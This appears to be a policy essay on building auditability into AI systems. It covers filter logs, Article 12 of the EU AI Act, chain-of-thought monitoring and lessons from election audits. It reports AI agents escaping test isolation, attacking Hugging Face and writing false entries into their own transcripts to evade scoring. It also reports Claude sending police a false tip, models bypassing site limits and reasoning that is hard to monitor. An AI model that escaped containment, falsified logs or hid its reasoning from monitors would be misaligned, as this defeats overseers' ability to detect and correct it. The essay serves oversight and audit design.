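In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) altered, reordered, inserted or deleted entries in a similar log in 2,000 random trials, and the software detected the tampering every time. This is good evidence that the software works as designed, although the way hash chains work made success almost certain. Neither system can tell whether an entry was true when somebody wrote it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the entries it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it. The setting that disabled Anthropic's filters for contractors also disabled their logging, and a hash chain would have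 preserved the log with those entries missing.

### Switches and interfaces for auditors

OpenAI could let outsiders test GPT-5 without its filters because the filters were separate from the model. If a developer builds one network that both screens requests and answers them, nobody can cleanly measure either function alone. The developer should therefore decide whether to separate the two functions while designing the software.

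Any switch that turns off a safeguard adds a way for that safeguard to fail, as Anthropic's contractor setting showed. A safer switch would work only in a test environment, turn the safeguard back on after a fixed time, and log each use.

A standing interface lets an auditor keep checking after the main audit ends. For the filter, the interface could show the current version, the cut-off score and every deployment, and alert the auditor when any of these changed. It should be read-only, so that someone who steals the auditor's password can't turn anything off. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to show an auditor directly. The auditor would then have to check that system too, since a poor summary could leave out an important log entry.

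Officials can demand access to an AI system even if it has no permanent interface for auditors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the AI Office order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and to retain data and documents. Such an order can stop a company from deleting its logs, but officials still won't have any logs that the company never kept.

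### Identifying agents

An agent's actions often affect systems that its developer doesn't run. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assess three ways to track these actions: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They point out that the company running an agent can see everything it does, while an outside service sees only the requests it receives. A shared identifier would let investigators match the two sets of records.

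In the Hugging Face attack, identifiers on the agents' requests could have quickly shown whose agents they were and how many took part. But an agent that has escaped its controls may leave its identifier off, so the developer's network would have to attach it to all outgoing traffic. Even then, an agent that found another route out would be anonymous. Chan and colleagues add that there is no reliable way to tell when an agent has created other agents. The delegation field in Bindschaedler and colleagues' log would help only if the new agents also used the recorder.

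Official work on this is at an early stage. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to link each action to a person's authorisation. The planned project starts with agents that a business runs itself and leaves out unknown agents from outside, which were the problem Hugging Face had.

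### Article 12 and the logging standards

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it once it is on the market, and oversee its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

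The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by EU product legislation. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Article 12 is of limited use for the filter claim because it applies only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot is not usually one. The article also doesn't require tamper-evident storage, so a company could comply with the wording using a log that its own administrators can edit without leaving a trace.

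Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail on logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and links it to the Act. Neither was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). By early December, the Commission had formally recognised only one standard under the Act, which covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Companies that follow it are presumed to meet the Act's quality management rules, but no logging standard gives them the same presumption yet.

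VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention would all trigger logging, and companies would decide who can read, change or delete the entries. But most of the log contents VDE lists concern errors, such as error codes, failed operations and recovery attempts. A filter that someone has switched off produces no errors, so the system has to record each time the filter runs for an auditor to notice when a record is missing. The draft sets no fixed format, which makes it easier to adopt but means that auditors have to learn each company's logs from scratch.

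### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and software or people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring this reasoning, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

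Whether the reasoning stays readable depends partly on how developers build and train the model. Some experimental designs have the model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and write less of it down. Press reports suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, although OpenAI has not clearly confirmed it. Models may also learn to leave out whatever training punishes, so many researchers ask developers not to reward or penalize models for what their reasoning says, even though doing so might make the reasoning look better.

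Readable reasoning may still be misleading. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting hints about the answer in questions and examining cases where the model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Davies and Bearman describe three ways reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer, and recommend a separate test for each.

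| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes reasons to justify it | Add a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing gives the model more computing steps, but the words do not describe what it computes | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether the answers change as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether performance drops |

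Results also depend on how a tester runs each test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the placement and delivery of these cues affect how faithful a model's stated reasoning is. A developer that publishes a single faithfulness score has therefore shown little about the model's faithfulness in other situations.

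Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks too difficult to complete without written reasoning, because they had to write down at least some of the real steps. OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure about GPT-6 Astra is therefore worrying. The company reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that it could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. It was also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at deliberately controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

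Other developers reported smaller changes. Anthropic found slightly more of this control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still legible. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank them on these results.

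A model's written reasoning is strong evidence of a problem if it contains a line like "I'll delete the logs so nobody notices", but reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence of safety, since the model may have left out or disguised its real reasons. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of the model's design. These outsiders could then repeat the developers' tests and find out whether the model needs to write its reasoning down at all.

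Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their log because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because a model's provider may forbid customers to record it. These reasons are sensible for a business that uses someone else's model but less convincing for the developer, which could store the reasoning in encrypted form for investigators. Investigators would still need the filter's own records, because a model might write that a request has passed the biology filter when it has no information about whether the filter ran.

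### Checking the filter from its logs

To show that every request passed through the filter, at least three parts of the system have to keep records. The gateway, which receives requests, gives each one a number. The filter records its decision under that number, and the server running the model records each answer under the same number. Three requests might produce these entries:

| Request | Gateway | Filter | Model server |
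|---|---|---|---|
| 7001 | Received from public app | Filter 3.2, cut-off 50, score 12, allowed | Version 4.1 answered |
| 7002 | Received from public app | Filter 3.2, cut-off 50, score 91, blocked | No entry |
| 7003 | No entry | No entry | Version 4.1 answered |

The auditor is looking for request 7003. It reached the model by another route, and neither the gateway nor the filter has a record of it.

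The auditor begins with the day's totals. Suppose the gateway received 1,000,000 requests, and the filter examined all of them, blocking 2,400 and allowing 997,600. The model server recorded 1,003,100 answers, so 5,500 of them have no matching filter decision. The gateway and filter figures agree with each other, so a developer who checked only those could honestly publish them as proof of full coverage.

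Software should compare the request numbers one by one, which it can easily do for a whole day's traffic, because the totals can match even when some requests bypass the filter. For example, the totals would be equal if 500 allowed requests crashed before the model answered and 500 others bypassed the filter. Each answer needs an earlier filter entry that allowed the request, or a recorded override with a name attached.

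If the auditor can examine only a sample, it has to come from the model server's records, because the filter's log contains none of the 5,500 unfiltered answers. A random sample of 300 of the day's answers from the server's records would have about an 81% chance of including at least one of them.

Sampling is more useful for checking whether the filter's entries are true. The developer gives the auditor the final hash of the day's log, so that the developer can't change any entries later without being detected. The auditor then picks 300 allowed requests at random, and the developer decrypts only those. The auditor checks that each request's text matches the hash in the log, runs it through filter 3.2 and compares the score with the recorded one. If all 300 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries for allowed requests are wrong. The auditor can also have experts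 read the 300 requests for dangerous ones that the filter missed. But dangerous requests are probably so rare in ordinary traffic that a separate test set is still the better way to measure the miss rate.

The auditor should also send harmless, marked requests through every known route, including internal tools and contractor platforms, and look for them in all three logs. A request missing from any log shows that its route bypasses part of the system, even if the developer's records look complete.

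At Anthropic, this comparison could have exposed the contractor problem on the first day if the model servers kept their own records, because roughly 400,000 answers a day would have had no filter entry. The comparison would not have exposed a copy of the model on a machine that kept no records or whose records never reached the auditor. An attestation can show which logging software a machine is running, but only for machines the auditor knows about.

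## Is built-in auditability better than auditing after the fact?

Built-in auditability and auditing after the fact overlap a great deal. An auditor who arrives after an incident works mostly from records that someone had already decided to keep, and those records are useful only once someone reads them. Developers and lawmakers must decide how much to spend on records before they know which questions will come up, and how much to leave to later investigators.

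The main argument for building auditability in is that auditors can't recover evidence that was never recorded. If a developer keeps a model's weights, an auditor can test the model years later, but can't reconstruct traffic that nobody logged. With good records, later checks should also take less work. Good records also make concealment harder, because a dishonest company would have to falsify several of them consistently.

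However, designers can't foresee every question an auditor will ask, and people or models may learn to produce records that look good. Full logs also put privacy and trade secrets at risk, and an early standard can lock in a poor way of keeping logs.

### Voting machines and paper ballots

Election officials have faced this choice for more than twenty years. In the early 2000s, many American polling places used touch-screen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. If the software saved a vote for the wrong candidate, a recount would read the same wrong vote.

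Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed judging voting system designs by whether they are software-independent, meaning that an unnoticed fault in the software can't cause an undetectable change in an election's result.

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, developed the idea further in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (2008). He imagines an attacker who can secretly replace all of a voting system's software. If the attacker could then steal an election without risk of detection, the system depends on its software. Paperless machines fail this test, but optical scanners pass because voters mark paper ballots before scanning, and officials can count them by hand.

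Rivest thinks it is effectively impossible to show that complex voting software has no serious errors. Nobody has to show this when there are paper ballots, so he advises people to "verify the election results, not the voting system". He also distinguishes a strong form of software independence, in which officials can correct a wrong result without rerunning the election, from a weak form, in which they can only detect that something went wrong.

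An optical-scan voting system counts as software-independent even if nobody ever checks the paper ballots, though Rivest thinks officials should always check them. Similarly, a developer could build an excellent AI log and never let an auditor see it.

One of his examples closely resembles the problem of unlisted AI deployments. If a polling place signs voters in on a computer that keeps no paper record, officials might count every ballot correctly and still be unable to establish how many ballots there should have been.

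### How many ballots must officials check?

Officials seldom need to recount every ballot to check an election result. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark, 2012) describes a method in which officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine's record of each one until they have strong evidence that the announced winner really won. If they don't find it, they count all the paper ballots by hand. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result.

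Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the machines report 52,500 votes to 47,500. The margin is 5,000 votes. Misreading one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, by moving a vote from one candidate to the other. So if the reported winner didn't win, the machines must have misread at least 2,500 ballots, or 2.5% of the total.

The chance that *n* randomly chosen ballots include none of those is at most (1 − 0.025)ⁿ, which falls to 10% when *n* is 91. Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit is slightly stricter, so that the audit can tolerate a few errors. It divides 4.8 by the margin, which gives 96 ballots. If one ballot shows that the machine overstated the margin by one vote, for example by reading a blank ballot as a vote for the winner, the auditors need 124. These numbers hardly depend on turnout, so 96 ballots without errors would also be enough in an election with ten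 million voters.

This method works only if the machine saved its reading of each ballot in a form that auditors can match to the paper. Without those records, auditors can still draw ballots at random and check whether the winner's lead appears in the sample, but at this margin they would need roughly 2,000 ballots on average. Saving the records reduces the work about twentyfold, which is good evidence that built-in records can make later checks much less work.

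### Why AI has no paper ballot

A paper ballot is good evidence because the voter marks it before any software is involved, anyone can read it, and the marks are exactly what the election is supposed to count. Most AI safety claims have no comparable evidence. If a developer says its model has no hidden aims, auditors have no record of the model's real aims to check against. They can't yet read those aims reliably from the weights, and the model's written reasoning isn't independent evidence because the model itself produces it.

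Some parts of the filter claim can be checked more independently. An expert can measure the miss rate by reading requests and deciding whether they are dangerous without relying on the filter, much as an official reads ballots by hand. An auditor can check coverage by comparing the separate records of the gateway, the filter and the model server. But all three systems are software on the developer's computers, so one fault or intruder could affect them all.

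Users can keep their own copies of what they asked and what the model answered. A developer could attach a signed receipt to each answer, and auditors could check a sample of users' receipts against the log. Some cryptographic voting systems already give voters a similar receipt, which lets them check their vote without revealing whom they voted for. Receipts wouldn't help with a deployment whose users never talk to the auditor, though.

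Auditability is also easier to build into elections because a voting machine's designers know in advance that the main question is who won, and they can design the record to show it. An AI developer might later have to explain a missing filter, a false answer to an auditor or an attack by its own agents, and each requires different evidence.

Rivest would prefer to avoid software-dependent voting systems. If officials considered certifying one, he would expect something like published source code and a formal proof that the software is correct. Nobody can supply such a proof for a large language model, so AI auditors have to rely heavily on methods that Rivest considers inadequate for elections. One is parallel testing, in which officials test voting machines while an election is under way. He objects that malicious software might receive a signal that it is being tested.

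### What on-road tests found at Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold many diesel cars with software of roughly this kind. Official emissions tests ran cars on laboratory rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The software detected the test and ran the pollution controls fully, then reduced them on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. California and federal regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

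The Volkswagen case strongly supports checking from outside after the fact. The researchers didn't need the company's records, and more records from the cars' own software might have made the deception more convincing. But Volkswagen had been selling these cars in the United States for about five years before the results came out. The check also depended on exhaust coming out of a pipe, where anyone with the right instrument can measure it.

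European regulators have since made on-road measurement part of the official process, starting with new car models in 2017. A regulator could do something similar with AI by sending test requests from ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify as the regulator's. This could expose a filter that works properly only during official tests, but it wouldn't cover ways of accessing the AI that are closed to the public.

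### What flight recorders miss

Flight recorders let investigators reconstruct a crash that nobody survived, but only from what the designers chose to record.

In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs. Its recorder stored only a few measurements, and the rudder's position wasn't one of them. The US National Transportation Safety Board couldn't determine the cause. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, and its recorder hadn't stored the rudder's position either. The board attributed the second crash to a rudder fault in 1999 and the first in 2001. American regulators meanwhile required airliners to record many more measurements, including the rudder's position.

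The designers had not foreseen the question, as critics of built-in auditability would expect. But the measurements they had chosen, such as speed and heading, still helped investigators work out how the planes had moved, and the regulators responded by requiring planes to record more data.

How long records are kept can be just as important. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the event.

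### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's records made possible the most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another used an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test in July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

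Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its own investigation was sound.

The team relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each with an agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and on a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had improvised the board. Nobody had designed it as an audit record, but OpenAI was able to copy it afterwards.

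METR had both the messages and the transcripts, so it could check one against the other. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this, METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is much like matching a paper ballot to its electronic entry, and METR could not have done it with the transcripts alone.

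Other gaps were harder to fill. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing available. The team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Resets of the agents' computers had also removed small parts of most transcripts, so METR thinks it had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It is easy to arrange in advance to record the exact time of every action and keep copies that survive a reset, but very hard to recreate the missing information later.

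Who chooses the records matters too. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave it 1,196 mostly complete transcripts of agents that had used the main board, some of them already in the first set. METR substantially revised its report as a result.

The incident also supports the worry that records can be gamed. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries about what an agent had done. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones.

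This seems to go beyond what agents had managed before. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, none of which involved agents effectively disabling monitors or erasing evidence from their transcripts or other logs. METR found no successful erasure in July either, but the false entries show that developers should keep logs where the agents can't reach them.

The message board was also at risk, because agents had administrator access to the system that hosted it by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly sent hashes of the messages to an outsider, METR could have checked whether anyone had changed the older ones.

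Reading the records was expensive. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied for free. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The model made errors that took METR some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also couldn't rule out that some of the model's reports were deliberately false. Even with nearly complete records, METR had to rely on an unreliable model to read them, and an investigator without free credits might not have been able to do the analysis at all.

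OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI now watches its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely. The activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face had begun in May, so closer monitoring might have caught the problem weeks earlier.

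### Anthropic's search through its own records

Anthropic's searches show that old transcripts can help answer a question nobody had in mind when saving them. On 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for models that had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had noticed.

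The search was incomplete, however, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered this gap in its own review in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside audit by METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and that Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

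In October Anthropic reported less serious cases, including models that had submitted real forms or worked around website restrictions. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved but didn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders therefore can't ask most of the organisations for their own account.

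In one case that became public in more detail, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

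Anthropic called the police 81 days after the tip, and for the first 72 of those days it did not know that anything had happened. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that the review started with cybersecurity tests and only later covered tests that used real websites. If the test software had alerted someone whenever a model submitted a form, Anthropic could have told the police the same day. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

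The transcript was still useful once somebody read it. Claude had been working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and its instructions barred logging in or sharing personal information but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic provisionally believes the model was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police could confirm from their own records when the tip arrived, but not why Claude sent it.

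OpenAI let outsiders read its transcripts, but Anthropic conducted the October review itself, so the public has to trust Anthropic's account of what else it found. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That seems right for Anthropic's break-ins, but not for the attack on Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion itself and announced it before OpenAI took responsibility. Victims' records are very useful evidence because the developer doesn't control them, but many victims never notice an attack.

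METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would help auditors find patterns they couldn't see in any single transcript.

### Privacy, secrets and bad standards

The transcripts most useful for answering unforeseen questions are also the most sensitive. Those from the Hugging Face attack came from tests, not customers, yet OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 unedited snippets of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report included more than 100. Customers' conversations need stronger protection. A paper ballot stays secret because it carries no name, but removing names from chatbot logs isn't enough, because people often reveal who they are in what they write.

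Early standards can also do harm. After the disputed 2000 presidential election, the US Congress gave states money for new voting machines and required the machines to produce a paper record for audits. Many states bought paperless touch-screen machines, which could meet the requirement by printing their electronic records, so any errors in memory would also appear in the printout. Rivest and Wack did not circulate their definition until 2006, and some states spent years replacing machines they had recently bought.

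AI logging rules could have the same problem. Article 12 of the EU AI Act already allows logs that a company's own administrators can edit. To avoid this, lawmakers should specify what an outsider must be able to find out and leave the format open. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* takes a similar approach to voting machines. It says an auditable system should, among other things, preserve records, support sampling, and help people detect, diagnose and correct errors.

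### Which claims need records in advance?

None of the AI cases compares the two approaches directly. OpenAI and Anthropic had different incidents, records and investigators, so the cases can't show how much time or money better logs would have saved. They also can't show whether good logs deter companies from hiding things. Researchers could estimate the savings by planting the same faults in two copies of a system, one with detailed logs and one without, and comparing how many faults auditors find and how long they take.

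The evidence is still good enough to treat different claims differently.

| Claim | What developers should build in | What an auditor can check later |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an ability | Little, apart from keeping the weights | Whether it can do the task |
| The model lacks an ability or a hidden aim | Training records and saved checkpoints | Whether tests can bring it out; neither approach settles the claim |
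| The company followed a process | Dated records of decisions | Whether staff remember it the same way |
| Every request passes through the filter | Separate logs with matching request numbers | Whether some public routes lack the filter |
| The filter misses under 1% of a test set | A saved copy of each filter version | The miss rate on new requests of the same kind |
| The tested model is the one in use | Attestation or deployment records | Whether the answers differ noticeably |
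| No deployment runs without the filter | An automatic list of every machine that loads the model | Whether records or staff reveal others; neither approach settles the claim |

Developers have the strongest reason to build in records of coverage and model identity, because later tests can't prove either. Records of decisions matter almost as much, because people forget or leave the company.

An ability or a miss rate can usually wait for later testing, as long as the developer has saved the exact version in question.

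More logging wouldn't settle claims about hidden aims, because even complete training records and checkpoints can't establish that the finished model has none.

For unfiltered deployments, an automatic list would help with an honest mistake like Anthropic's contractor setting. It would help much less if a company deliberately ran a copy of the model on machines outside the list. To find that copy, an auditor would probably need a whistleblower, unexplained chip use or a victim who noticed something wrong.
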